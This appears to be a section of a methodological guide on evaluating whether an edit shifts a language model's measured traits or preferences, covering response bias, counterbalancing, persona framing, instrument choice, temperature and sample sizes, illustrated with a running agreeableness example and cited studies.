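For agreeableness, the correlation was −0.69 among people and +0.61 among models, which means response bias accounted for about 16% of the variation between people and 81% of the variation between models. Across all five traits, these shares ranged from 9% to 16% for people and from 81% to 90% for models. Five of the models answered all 300 items with the same number. Excluding these models weakened the correlations, but all remained positive.

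Meyer and colleagues repeated the analysis without the negated items, and the correlations barely changed. This suggests that they aren't mainly due to models misreading negations, which are common in negatively keyed items.

These percentages describe differences between models, not the make-up of any one model's score. If developers train their models toward similar personalities, the models will differ little in their traits, and even a moderate bias will account for most of the remaining variation. The study did not compare models before and after an edit, but it does show that the bias varies widely between models, so an evaluator should not assume that an edit leaves the bias unchanged.

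Larger open models were only slightly less biased than small ones. Across personality and risk questionnaires and tasks, open models were on average about five times as biased as the average person, and proprietary models about two and a half times as biased. Some models leaned toward agreeing and others toward disagreeing, so a general tendency to please users can't fully explain the bias.

Unbalanced scales can also look more reliable than they are. Meyer and colleagues added 24 measures of risk-taking to the five personality scales and calculated how strongly the items within each measure correlated after reverse scoring. On measures with few or no negatively keyed items, Cronbach's alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96, which psychologists would normally take as evidence of a coherent trait. On balanced measures, the average correlation between items was close to zero. The more balanced the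 measure, the less consistent the models appeared (r = −0.95 across the 29 measures, compared with −0.41 for people).

The high reliability that Serapio-García and colleagues reported does not necessarily contradict this. The biographies in their prompts could create real differences in the trait, whereas Meyer and colleagues compared models in their default state. When a scale has few negatively keyed items, a high alpha may come from agreement bias alone.

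### Calculating the trait and the bias separately

The same model of an answer gives an estimate of each quantity for a single arm. Let P be the average raw answer to the positively keyed items and N the average raw answer to the negatively keyed items. On a scale from 1 to 5, whose midpoint is 3:

trait = 3 + (P − N) ÷ 2

response bias = (P + N) ÷ 2 − 3

The invented figures below show two edits that produce the same rise in the official agreeableness score.

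| | Unedited model | After an edit that changes the trait | After an edit that changes agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average raw answer, six positively keyed items | 4.00 | 4.15 | 4.75 |
| Average raw answer, four negatively keyed items | 2.25 | 2.10 | 3.00 |
| Official agreeableness score | 3.90 | 4.05 | 4.05 |
| Trait estimate | 3.88 | 4.03 | 3.88 |
| Response bias estimate | +0.13 | +0.13 | +0.88 |

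An evaluator using only the official score would report the same result for both edits. The separate averages show that one model became more willing to sympathise and less willing to insult people, while the other became more willing to agree with both kinds of statement.

The trait estimate gives the two groups of items equal weight, which corrects an unbalanced scale without new items but adds noise when one group is small. If the items vary equally and independently, the standard error is about 2% larger than that of the ordinary average for a scale with six items in one group and four in the other. For a scale with eight and two, it is 25% larger because two items carry half the weight.

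The bias estimate for a single arm can be misleading. A model may completely reject "Insult people" but only moderately agree with "Sympathize with others' feelings" simply because the first statement is more extreme, and the formula would count this as a lean toward disagreement. The change in the estimate after an edit is easier to interpret because both arms use the same items.

### Opinion surveys

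Most opinion questions have no negatively keyed counterpart, so the answer options need more attention. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, 25 questions from a US census survey. They defined A-bias as the probability that a model picks the option labelled "A", averaged over answer orders, minus the probability expected by chance. With two options, a model that picks "A" 80% of the time has an A-bias of 0.3.

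All the models had substantial A-bias, and it was strongest in those with a few billion parameters or fewer. Depending on the order of the two answers to the question about a person's sex, GPT-2 could appear to represent a population with far too many women or far too many men. When the researchers averaged over the possible orders, the models without instruction tuning chose almost evenly among the answers, whatever the question. Instruction-tuned models showed more variation between questions, but GPT-4's answers were closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions. Averaging over option orders removes the bias, but the remaining answers may reflect very little opinion.

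In 2024, Röttger and colleagues raised a related problem with the Political Compass Test, an online quiz that places people on a left–right and an authoritarian–libertarian axis. As Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) summarise the result in *Randomness, Not Representation*, small changes in phrasing could move the answers by more than the differences between preferences.

These early findings have held up in part. *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) applied ten changes of wording and answer format to World Values Survey questions and ran more than 167,000 simulated interviews with nine models. All the models favoured the last option to some degree, whereas A-bias favours the option that usually comes first. Larger models were generally more robust, but every model remained sensitive to paraphrases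 and to several changes made at once.

Khan and colleagues compared such effects with real differences between countries. They gave 180 survey questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at temperature 0. They reversed the order of the options and, separately, changed whether the model had to reply with a number or the text of the answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, either change often moved the average answer by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries. That standard deviation equals 0.46 on a scale from 1 to 5, about three times the shift in the running example. The comparison makes the format effects look somewhat larger than they are, because a country's average smooths out the differences between its people. For an evaluator, the size of the effects matters more than the comparison with countries.

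Editing a model can change its position bias, which an evaluator may mistake for a shift in opinion. Suppose the unedited model chooses "support" in 80% of replies when that option comes first and 50% when it comes second, while the edited model chooses it in 90% and 40%. Both models average 65% across the two orders, so support has not changed, but an evaluator who always lists "support" first would report a rise of ten percentage points.

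### Forced choices and free text

The number of options can also affect a model's answers. Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between saving lives in different countries and concluded that it valued some nationalities more than others. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparisons with two answer scales, asking about each pair in both orders. On a four-point scale without a neutral option, GPT-4o again favoured some countries. On a five-point scale, it chose "No preference" every time.

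Khan and colleagues see the ranking as largely a product of the forced choice. But a model that answers neutrally may still have a preference, since it may have learned to choose the neutral option whenever a question sounds sensitive. When an evaluator is testing an edit and both arms always choose the midpoint, the measured shift is zero even if a forced choice would have revealed a difference. When neutral answers are common, it is worth running both scales, with and without a midpoint, and reporting the share of neutral answers in each arm.

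Some evaluators force a choice by reading token probabilities instead of letting the model write an answer. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues took the probabilities of the option letters and rescaled them to add up to one, which discards everything else the model might have written. If "A" has a probability of 3% and "B" 2%, rescaling gives 60% and 40%, although the model would have started its reply differently 95% of the time. A prompt edit that changes how often the model begins with a refusal or an explanation could change these percentages even if the model's opinion stays the same.

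Schelb and colleagues avoid the problem by having the model write its answer and then matching the text to an option. This adds a different source of error, because some replies match no option. In their tests, the program rejected 2.0% of replies to a plain prompt and 1.2% of replies to a prompt that specified a structured output format. These rejections matter if their rate differs between arms, for instance because the edited model declines to answer more often.

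An evaluator can also remove the options. Huang had models state a decision in their own words, and a judge model recorded which course of action they chose. Two judge models agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both scored. The results also correlated with graded ratings of the same dilemmas (median r = 0.87), which suggests that both methods measured something beyond the answer format.

The graded ratings varied much less across equivalent forms than the yes-or-no answers did. For a single dilemma, the ratings' typical spread was 0.14 on a scale from −1 to 1, whereas the biases in yes-or-no answers reached 0.9. But a spread of 0.14 on that scale is equivalent to 0.28 on a scale from 1 to 5, so graded ratings need counterbalancing too.

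### Counterbalancing the questionnaire

Counterbalancing means giving each possible bias equal opportunity to push the score up and down. The three main methods cancel different biases.

| Method | Lean toward a position | Lean toward a label | Lean toward agreeing | Lean toward both ends of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for positively and negatively keyed items | Cancels | Cancels | Cancels | Remains |
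| Both scale directions | Cancels | Cancels | Remains | Remains |
| Labels rotated among the options | Remains | Cancels | Remains | Remains |

Balanced keying is the most useful method because it counteracts any bias toward one end of the scale, whatever the cause. Reversing the scale does not remove a bias toward agreeing, because a model that favours "Very Accurate" can still choose it in its new position. Consistent with this, Meyer and colleagues found that reversing the scale for every item did not remove the link between unbalanced keying and apparent reliability. They suggest reversing the scale for only half the items, but have not tested this.

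The other two methods are still worth using because opinion questions often cannot be reversed, and balanced keying works imperfectly when answers are near the end of the scale. Comparing the two scale directions also shows whether an effect depends on the format. If the agreeableness shift is +0.40 with the usual scale and −0.10 with the reversed one, the average is 0.15, but the effect is mainly a change in how the model uses the scale.

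For the running example, the evaluator could write twenty prompt versions, ten with the usual scale direction and ten with it reversed. Within each group, half the versions could label the options with numbers and half with letters, rotating the letters so that none always has the same meaning. Both arms then receive all twenty versions. The tool in *QSTN* (2025) can automate much of this by reversing or shuffling answer options and changing their labels. The scoring program must undo each reversal, and the evaluator can include a few statements with obvious answers to check whether the model is using the scale correctly.

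The report should then give the agreeableness shift with the two kinds of item weighted equally, the shift under each scale direction, and the agreement bias before and after the edit. It should also give the share of answers at 1 or 5 in each arm, since no method in the table cancels a tendency to choose the ends of the scale. That share cannot show whether the model has become more agreeable or only more emphatic, but a large rise is a reason not to treat the score alone as evidence that the trait has changed.

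## Persona framing and the choice of instrument

After settling the wordings and answer formats, the evaluator has to choose a persona for the model to answer as and an instrument, which is a method of eliciting and scoring a disposition. The IPIP questionnaire is one instrument, and ratings of the model's replies to ordinary users are another. Two instruments for the same disposition can give unrelated results, so a rise of 0.15 on an agreeableness questionnaire may not appear anywhere else in the edited model's behavior.

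### Whose disposition the score describes

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a language model learns to simulate many characters during its initial training, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) also treats the assistant as a privileged character, and describes evidence for a second, "evil" character that can appear without being requested. If this is right, an edit could change the Assistant's traits or make the model more likely to answer as another character.

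A score can measure how the default assistant behaves, how it describes itself, or how the model plays a character named in the prompt. Each kind of score supports a different claim about the edit.

| What the evaluator measures | Example | Claim that a higher score supports |
|---|---|---|
| The default assistant's behaviour | People rate replies to ordinary requests for advice | The edited assistant treats users more agreeably |
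| The default assistant's self-description | The IPIP questionnaire with no persona | The edited model describes itself as more agreeable |
| The model with a persona | The IPIP questionnaire, answered as a strict teacher | The edited model plays this teacher as more agreeable |

The assistant and the persona can appear in the same reply. In an example from *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B, prompted to be a researcher and asked who it was, answered that it was a researcher, then added that it had no personal experiences or opinions and relied on its training data. If it had answered with a number from 1 to 5, the evaluator could not have told whether the number described the assistant or the persona.

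This matters if the edit weakens the model's ability to stay in character. Suppose the strict teacher scores 2.0 for agreeableness and the default assistant 3.9. If the edited model answers a third of the items as the assistant, its score as the teacher rises to about 2.6, although neither character has become more agreeable.

### How personas and contexts change the answers

A persona with very little detail may not change a model's answers. Schelb and colleagues identified personas only by "Mr." or "Ms." and a surname from one of five ethnic groups. They collected 2,750 responses per model on a questionnaire about seeking gains and avoiding losses, and found no significant differences between personas. More detailed personas have larger effects, and in tests by Tosato and colleagues they also changed how much the answers varied.

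Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024), in *Stick to your Role!*, tested whether personas keep their values when the conversation turns to an unrelated topic. They had 21 models play characters such as Gandalf, hold a short conversation about grammar, jokes, poems, history or chess, and then answer a 40-item values questionnaire. For each value, they ranked the characters after each topic and correlated the rankings. With 60 Tolkien characters, the most stable model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, reached a correlation of 0.43, compared with 0.66 in a human study that followed 20-year-olds for eight years.

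In longer conversations, the personas drifted toward a similar set of values. For the same model, the correlation fell from 0.42 after three messages to 0.15 after 43. Without a persona, Mixtral ranked its own ten values in much the same order across topics (r = 0.84), and this ranking did not become less stable in longer conversations. These models are old, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

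The task can change a model's measured preferences even without a persona. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between pairs of options while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six qualities, such as how interesting their cultures were. Country preferences differed significantly between two of these contexts in 37% of 300 comparisons, where chance alone would produce about 5%. In another experiment, changing the context altered the rates at which models traded one outcome for another by a median factor of 2.47. Paraphrasing the prompt or changing the temperature had much smaller effects.

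Every model favoured countries in the Global North more under the bare prompt, which set no task, than it did on average across contexts. The bare prompt was therefore not a neutral midpoint, and an evaluator who uses only a bare questionnaire is testing one particular context, which may differ from the one in which people use the model.

Changes of context may affect average scores less than finer patterns. Yuan (2026), in *The Dual Nature of LLM Persona*, had GPT-4o answer the 50-item IPIP questionnaire as American and Chinese-American personas while varying the question order, which Yuan calls the frame. The information in the five trait scores degraded by 21% when the order was random. The information in the correlations between items degraded by 42% when the orders did not match, but largely recovered when they did. An evaluator studying how an edit changes the relationships between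 items therefore needs to use the same question orders in both arms.

### When to hold the frame fixed

In the rest of this section, a frame means the persona, system prompt and task that surround the question. Both arms must receive the same frames, but whether to use one frame or several depends on the claim.

If the claim is about one product, the evaluator should use that product's system prompt throughout, because variation across other prompts is irrelevant. If the claim is about the default assistant, the evaluator should use no persona but still vary the task if people use the assistant for many things. To claim that an edit raises agreeableness whatever persona the model adopts, the evaluator needs to test a varied set of personas and should report the shift for each, because a higher average could come from a large rise in a few personas and no change in the rest.

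The default assistant is the natural choice for the main result in the running example. Testing three or four ordinary tasks, such as giving advice or commenting on a draft, can then show whether the shift depends on the context. Personas are worth adding only if users will assign them.

### Whether questionnaire scores predict behaviour

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, compared what eight open models reported about themselves with the replies they were likely to give to users. To measure the latter, the researchers calculated the probability that each model would write each of 520 possible replies to real requests. In an earlier study, people had rated how well each reply matched their own thinking, which linked the replies to particular values and traits.

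Two versions of a values questionnaire ranked a model's values similarly, with an average correlation of 0.74, but the correlation between the longer version and the model's reply probabilities was only 0.31. Assigning the models personas with a particular age, gender, education level or political leaning widened the gap. Their questionnaire answers shifted in ways that resembled real differences between human groups, but their reply probabilities did not.

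One reason may be that models recognise what a questionnaire item measures. The models could usually identify the trait or value behind a questionnaire item, but almost never the one behind a reply. Song and colleagues then rewrote the items to make them less obvious, for example by changing "is talkative" to "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". In the personality questionnaire, the trait being measured then explained 24% of the variation between items, down from 49%. A model may therefore give consistent answers partly because it can identify which items measure the same trait.

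In the same paper, Song and colleagues come closest to testing an edit by comparing four models before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. Questionnaire scores for socially desirable values rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, while the corresponding reply scores rose in seven and fell in five. Across all ten values, the two patterns of change had an average cosine similarity of −0.10, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relationship.

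The reply scores changed in a similar pattern across the four models (0.78), so the changes were not random. Some of that similarity could come from reply length, because the method sums the log-probabilities of all the tokens in a reply. Instruction tuning is also a much larger intervention than most edits. Even so, the result shows that one edit can shift a questionnaire profile and a measure of likely replies in unrelated ways.

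Human personality traits may describe language models poorly. To test this, Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 questionnaire items about behaviours such as refusing harmless requests and adding unwanted disclaimers. Each model answered every item 30 times, and 151 people rated samples of the models' replies to ordinary prompts. The average correlation between the models' self-descriptions and the human ratings was 0.09, although the questionnaire's scales had a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.93. Verbosity had the highest correlation, 0.40, but with only 25 models this was not clearly different from zero.

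Contreras also found almost no correlation (r = −0.07) between how models ranked when asked directly about a behaviour and how they ranked when asked to choose what they would do in a scenario. Changing the question can therefore change the ranking even when both versions rely on self-description.

Questions about a specific task can predict behaviour better than questions about broad personality traits. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) asked 11 models about their intentions and attitudes toward particular tasks, such as how carefully they meant to play a card game. On three tasks involving risk, sycophancy and honesty, these answers had an average correlation of 0.40 with behaviour in the same conversation. The best Big Five traits reached only 0.06 to 0.07.

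Part of that success came from the models seeing their earlier answers. When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, the correlation for sycophancy fell from 0.47 to −0.07, while the one for honesty fell only from 0.67 to 0.53. An evaluator who wants to predict behaviour from self-description should therefore ask about the specific behaviour and test it in a separate conversation.

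Most of these studies compare different models, or one model under different settings. A weak correlation between questionnaire answers and behaviour across models means that a shift in the answers alone is weak evidence of a change in behaviour. It does not prove that an edit will affect only the questionnaire.

### Hung's comparison of five instruments

Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, measured how far a model's apparent preferences depend on the instrument. Eight models answered questions about 15 outcomes, including shutdown, human oversight and repetitive work, through five instruments:

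- a forced choice between two outcomes
- a series of offers that gave the model points in exchange for accepting an outcome, with the intensity of the outcome expressed in numbers
- the same kind of series with the intensity expressed in words
- a direct question about the rate at which the model would trade one outcome for another
- a prediction of the model's own forthcoming choice

Hung repeated every combination five times. This required 11,400 scored answers for a planned 3,000 scores, because most scores combine several answers.

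Hung analysed the scores with generalisability theory, which divides their variance among the features of a measurement. One part, with a variance of 0.0279, consists of differences in how models rank the outcomes that stay the same across instruments. Another, with a variance of 0.1963, consists of differences that change with the instrument. The share of model-specific variance that depends on the instrument is therefore:

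0.1963 ÷ (0.1963 + 0.0279) = 87.6%

Random error can produce some apparent dependence on the instrument, so Hung simulated 200 studies in which each model had the same preferences on every instrument. The share averaged 0.278 in these simulations, and its 95th percentile was 0.365. The observed share, 0.876, was higher than in any simulation. It stayed between 0.777 and 0.934 when Hung left out any one instrument, any one model, or four outcomes that did not fit the verbal scale well.

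The generalisability coefficient is the share of variance in the measured profiles that comes from differences consistent across instruments. With five instruments and five repeats, and a variance of 0.3279 between repeats, it is:

0.0279 ÷ (0.0279 + 0.1963 ÷ 5 + 0.3279 ÷ 25) = 0.348

A common standard for decisions about individual cases is a coefficient of 0.80. With five instruments, the coefficient is 0.348, so the ratio of consistent variance to the remaining variance is 0.348 ÷ 0.652, or 0.534. If the number of repeats stays at five, this ratio grows in proportion to the number of instruments, so each instrument adds about 0.107. A coefficient of 0.80 requires a ratio of 0.80 ÷ 0.20, or 4, and therefore about 38 instruments (4 ÷ 0.107).

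Repeating the same questions raises the coefficient much less than adding instruments does. Increasing the repeats from five to ten would raise it from 0.348 to 0.378, while increasing the instruments from five to ten would raise it to 0.516. A single instrument used once would give a coefficient of 0.051.

The estimate of 38 assumes that the new instruments would be about as varied as the original five, some of which were near duplicates. Averaged over the models, the forced choice and the prediction of that choice ranked the outcomes almost identically (r = 0.99), and the numerical and verbal series also agreed (r = 0.86). But the forced choice was almost uncorrelated with the numerical series (r = 0.01) and negatively correlated with the verbal one (r = −0.29). Hung acknowledges that scoring the verbal series in the wrong direction could explain the negative correlation.

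Some preferences were much more consistent than the average suggests. Analysed separately, attitudes to human oversight had a coefficient of 0.894. For four outcomes, including the deletion of the model's weights and the loss of memory between conversations, Hung could not distinguish any consistent difference between models from noise.

There are several reasons not to apply these figures directly to an edit. Hung did the work in a research sprint and had no time to build a planned behavioural task, so none of the five instruments measured behaviour. Claude, Llama and Hermes were missing some scores, so the balanced analysis covered only the other five models. Hung also standardised the scores within each model and instrument, which removes overall differences in level. The results therefore concern how a model ranks outcomes, whereas a shift in agreeableness is a change in the level of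 one trait.

Most importantly, the study compares different models. An edited model resembles its original more closely than it resembles another company's model, so more of the instrument's effect may cancel in a paired comparison. Nobody can tell from Hung's data how much.

### What a precise shift on one instrument can support

A measured shift has three parts:

measured shift = general shift + instrument-specific shift + random error

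The general shift is the part that would also appear with other instruments. Using more prompt versions and repeats reduces the random error but leaves the instrument-specific part unchanged, so a single instrument cannot separate that part from the general shift.

With a standard error of 0.06, the observed 0.15 is significant evidence that agreeableness scores on the IPIP questionnaire have risen. Now suppose the true shift varies between instruments with a standard deviation of 0.10, after conversion to the same scale. For a claim about agreeableness in general, the standard error becomes:

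√(0.06² + 0.10²) = 0.117

The detection threshold then rises from 0.12 to 0.23. Repeating the questionnaire until its random error was negligible would lower the threshold only to about 0.20, so a shift of 0.15 would still not support the general claim.

The 0.10 is invented, and two or three instruments are too few to estimate the real value well, but they can still show whether the claim needs to be narrower. An evaluator who has only the questionnaire should report that the edit raised the model's agreeableness score on that questionnaire, under the frames tested.

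### Choosing two or three instruments

The additional instruments should give the model different kinds of tasks. A second personality questionnaire would be a poor check on the first, since the two would agree simply by being so similar. For agreeableness, a reasonable set is the IPIP questionnaire, choices between actions in everyday scenarios, and ratings of the model's free-text replies to ordinary requests. The scenarios should avoid words that reveal the trait, such as "kind" or "cooperative". For example, a scenario could describe a colleague taking credit for someone else's work and offer responses that are equally sensible but differ in warmth.

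Raters should not know which arm a reply came from. A judge model can score most of the replies, but people should check a sample. In Contreras's study, models' descriptions of their own responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with judge models' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings. A judge model could therefore appear to confirm a questionnaire result that human ratings would not support.

Before scoring the edited model, the evaluator should run a pilot on the unedited one, because some instruments produce too few usable answers. In Hung's study, 92.3% of answers to the verbal series were usable, compared with 71.9% for the direct question about trade-offs, where Claude answered zero every time. The pilot should also test whether each instrument can register a change. If a system prompt tells the unedited model to be cold and uncooperative but its score on the scenarios stays the same,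 a later finding of no change is weak evidence that the edit had no effect.

The evaluator should choose one instrument in advance for the main result and use the others as checks. Otherwise the evaluator may be tempted to report whichever instrument gives the preferred answer. The raw shifts have different units, so the simplest comparison is whether they go in the same direction and whether each is distinguishable from zero.

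| Questionnaire | Scenario choices | Rated replies | Claim the results support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rise | Rise | The edited assistant is more agreeable on all three kinds of measure |
| Rises | Rise | No change | The edited model picks more agreeable options, but its replies to users have not changed |
| Rises | No change | No change | The edited model describes itself as more agreeable |
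| No change | No change | Rise | The edited model's replies have become more agreeable, which self-description did not reveal |

In this table, "no change" means the measurement was precise enough to rule out a meaningful shift. If the rated replies are too noisy for that, they neither confirm nor contradict the questionnaire, and the evaluator should limit the claim to self-description until they have collected more replies.

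## Temperature, repeated sampling and differences between servers

After settling the items, answer format and instrument, the evaluator has to choose the temperature, the number of answers to collect for each question, and the server that runs the two arms. Many evaluators set the temperature to 0 to remove sampling variance. This makes answers more repeatable, but it can also make a tiny change in the model look like a large shift, or hide a large change. It is safer to test at the temperature people will use, and either average many answers or read the model's probabilities directly.

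### How temperature changes an answer

Before choosing a token, a model computes a number called a logit for every possible token. The softmax formula turns these numbers into probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ ÷ T) ÷ sum of exp(zⱼ ÷ T) over all tokens j

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i and T is the temperature. Lowering the temperature widens the gaps between logits, which favours the most probable token, and raising it narrows them. Dividing by zero is impossible, so at temperature 0 the software takes the most probable token, a method called greedy decoding.

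When only two answers are possible, the odds of "yes" at temperature T are the odds at temperature 1 raised to the power 1 ÷ T. If a model answers "yes" to an item 55% of the time at temperature 1, the odds are 0.55 ÷ 0.45, or 1.22. At temperature 0.5 the odds become 1.22², or 1.49, so the probability of "yes" rises to 60%. At temperature 0 the model always answers "yes". The table applies the same formula to two invented edits.

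| Temperature | "Yes" before the edit | After an edit with a small effect | After an edit with a large effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 49% | 81% |
| 1 | 55% | 49% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 48% | 99.7% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

At temperature 0, an evaluator would report the six-point change as a complete reversal and the 40-point change as no change. Intermediate temperatures distort less, but at 0.5 the six-point change still looks twice as large as it is.

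The shift in agreeableness could vanish in the same way. Suppose that, after reverse scoring, the unedited model gets a 4 on every item 90% of the time and a 3 otherwise, for a mean of 3.90. The edited model gets a 4 95% of the time and a 5 otherwise, for a mean of 4.05. At temperature 0, both models score exactly 4.00. If instead three items were almost tied between 4 and 5, an edit that made 5 slightly more likely than 4 on each would raise the temperature-0 score by 0.3.

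Near ties can also exaggerate prompt sensitivity. If the probability of answering 4 is 51% under one wording and 49% under another, the answer at temperature 0 can move by a whole point. Tosato and colleagues ran most of their models at temperature 0, so part of the instability they found may come from near ties. Using many prompt versions reduces the problem, because each wording shifts the probabilities slightly and the answer to an item doesn't change in every version at once.

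### Whether a lower temperature reduces noise

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make scores more precise, using the example of a true-or-false test. At temperature 1, the model's probability of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. The questions' average scores then have a variance of 1/12, and randomly sampling each answer adds 1/6, for a total of 1/4. At temperature 0, the sampling variance disappears, but every question's average becomes either 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions to 1/4. The total is the same as with one sampled answer per question at temperature 1, but repeating the questions can no longer reduce it.

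Lowering the temperature can also change the mean score. In Miller's other example, the probabilities of a correct answer lie between 1/3 and 1, with a mean of 0.67. At temperature 0 the mean score rises to 0.75, because three-quarters of the questions have a probability above one half.

These examples are about one model's score. When an evaluator compares a model with its edited copy, temperature 0 can be more precise for the same number of answers. Suppose an edit moves the probability on each of Miller's evenly spread questions by five points, up or down at random. At temperature 0, the answer changes on about 5% of the questions, and the difference per question has a variance of 0.05. Sampling one answer per question at temperature 1 gives a variance of about 0.34, and reducing that to below 0.05 takes eight answers per question.

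A test with thousands of questions could use this, but a ten-item questionnaire is too short. If an edit raised the probability on all ten items by five points, there would be a 60% chance that no answer changed at temperature 0. The probabilities of real items are also unlikely to be evenly spread, which can make even the estimated average shift wrong.

### Evidence from trait and opinion questions

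Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025), in *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models*, gave a 60-item personality questionnaire to six small models at 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. Extraversion rose with temperature (r = 0.50) and neuroticism fell (r = −0.59), while agreeableness showed no significant trend (r = −0.19). They asked each question only once at each temperature, and because they pooled the six models, opposite trends in different models could have cancelled out. The agreeableness result is therefore little evidence that the trait is stable across temperatures in any one model.

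Other researchers found smaller effects. In *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), raising the temperature mainly changed the format and length of replies, while the numerical scores stayed largely stable. This may be partly because a model is nearly certain of its answer to many items, and temperature has little effect on a probability close to 100%. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) reports that models without a persona kept to a few answer categories whatever the temperature. On a six-item scale, the spread of their answers was equivalent to about 2.4 equally likely options per item, compared with 4.6 for people.

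Very high temperatures can also make many replies unusable. At 1.5, the open models in *Expressing Social Emotions* answered in the wrong format so often that the researchers discarded over 70% of replies. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) describes the choice of temperature as a compromise, because several survey items each drew only one answer at low temperatures, while more answers were invalid at high ones. The paper concludes that no temperature is naturally correct for a survey.

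It makes sense to test an edit at the temperature at which people will use the model. If that is unknown, the developer's recommended default is reasonable. The other sampling settings also need to match, especially top-p and top-k, which remove unlikely tokens before the next token is sampled. If a product runs at temperature 0, the evaluator should test it at that temperature with many prompt versions.

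### How many answers to collect

Small differences near an even split take many samples to detect. Telling 55% "yes" from 49% on a single item takes about 1,080 answers in each arm, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Telling 55% from 95% takes only about 15. If all ten items on a questionnaire moved by six points, 108 answers per item in each arm would be enough.

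It can be impossible to distinguish similar models by a single answer from each. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) compares two runs per day over 30 days. A model's two ratings of the same action on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.39 points on average for the Claude models and Gemini, and by 0.55 for Mistral. Ratings from different models generally differed by 0.67 to 0.88. But two settings of Claude Opus differed by only 0.38, about as much as each setting's own two ratings did. The difference between an edited model and its original may be just as small.

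Averaging several answers to each question reduces sampling variance, but not the variance between questions. In Miller's example with evenly spread probabilities, collecting K answers per question multiplies the variance of the score by:

(1 + 2 ÷ K) ÷ 3

| Answers per question | Variance, relative to one answer | Standard error, relative to one answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 67% | 82% |
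| 4 | 50% | 71% |
| 6 | 44% | 67% |
| 10 | 40% | 63% |
| No limit | 33% | 58% |

Four answers achieve three-quarters of the possible reduction in variance. After that, adding questions helps more than repeating them.

Repeated sampling continues to improve precision for longer in a paired comparison, because much of the variance between questions cancels. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models on benchmarks and found that sampling noise usually exceeded the noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical pair of models had to differ by 8 percentage points to be distinguishable with one answer per problem, but by only 2 to 4 points when each model's results were averaged over repeated answers.

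Wang also compared two training runs that started from the same model, which is closer to testing an edit. In that comparison, the noise from the choice of questions was only about a sixth of the sampling noise. Averaging 36 answers per question would reduce the sampling noise to the level of the question noise and cut the total standard error to about a quarter of its original size.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that extra repeats hardly matter. On a safety benchmark, using three prompts and three judge models instead of one of each reduced the standard error by 49%. Increasing to five prompts and eight repeats reduced it by only another 5%, at more than ten times the cost. But Messing was estimating overall averages, in which differences between items and judges do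 not cancel, whereas Wang was estimating differences between two models on the same questions. An evaluator testing an edit is making the same kind of comparison as Wang, although Messing's warning about neglecting prompts and judges still applies.

On the agreeableness scale, a model that splits evenly between two neighbouring answers has a standard deviation of 0.5 on each item. With 20 answers per item in each arm, sampling alone gives the shift a standard error of 0.05. The standard error can be at most 0.054 for an 80% chance of detecting a true shift of 0.15, which leaves almost no room for other noise.

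An evaluator with twenty prompt versions should ask each one once instead of asking one version twenty times. Both designs reduce sampling noise equally, but the first also averages out the effects of wording. A second answer to each version is still worth collecting because it shows how much of the variation comes from sampling and how much from the prompt.

The original and edited models may need different numbers of answers. In *DecoyCount* (2026), a test of visual counting, the standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.19 to 2.47 percentage points, depending on the model and condition. If a pilot shows that the standard deviation of answers is twice as large for the edited model as for the original, the most efficient split of a fixed total number of answers is to collect twice as many from the edited model.

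Repeats can also introduce a bias if the evaluator discards some of them. Kaplan gave a reasoning model 8,000 tokens per reply and asked again, up to three times, if it ran out before answering. The unmodified model almost never ran out, but a copy fine-tuned on correct medical advice did so at least once on 30% of questions, and a copy fine-tuned on harmful advice on 40%. In a separate experiment, replies whose reasoning Kaplan cut short looked somewhat less aligned than those the model finished on its own. The difference was within the margin of error, but if it is real, discarding unfinished replies could hide part of an edit's effect. The number of retries in each arm therefore belongs in the report.

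### Reading probabilities instead of sampling

If the model answers with a single digit, the evaluator can skip the random draw and calculate the average answer from the probabilities of the five digits:

expected answer = 1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂ + 3 × p₃ + 4 × p₄ + 5 × p₅

For the item that scores 3 with 10% probability and 4 with 90%, using the probabilities gives the mean of 3.90 from one call. On the yes-or-no item, one call per arm, two in total, would replace more than 2,000 sampled answers. In Miller's example, using probabilities gives the full two-thirds reduction in variance, which resampling only approaches. The evaluator can also use the softmax formula to calculate the score at other temperatures without running the model again.

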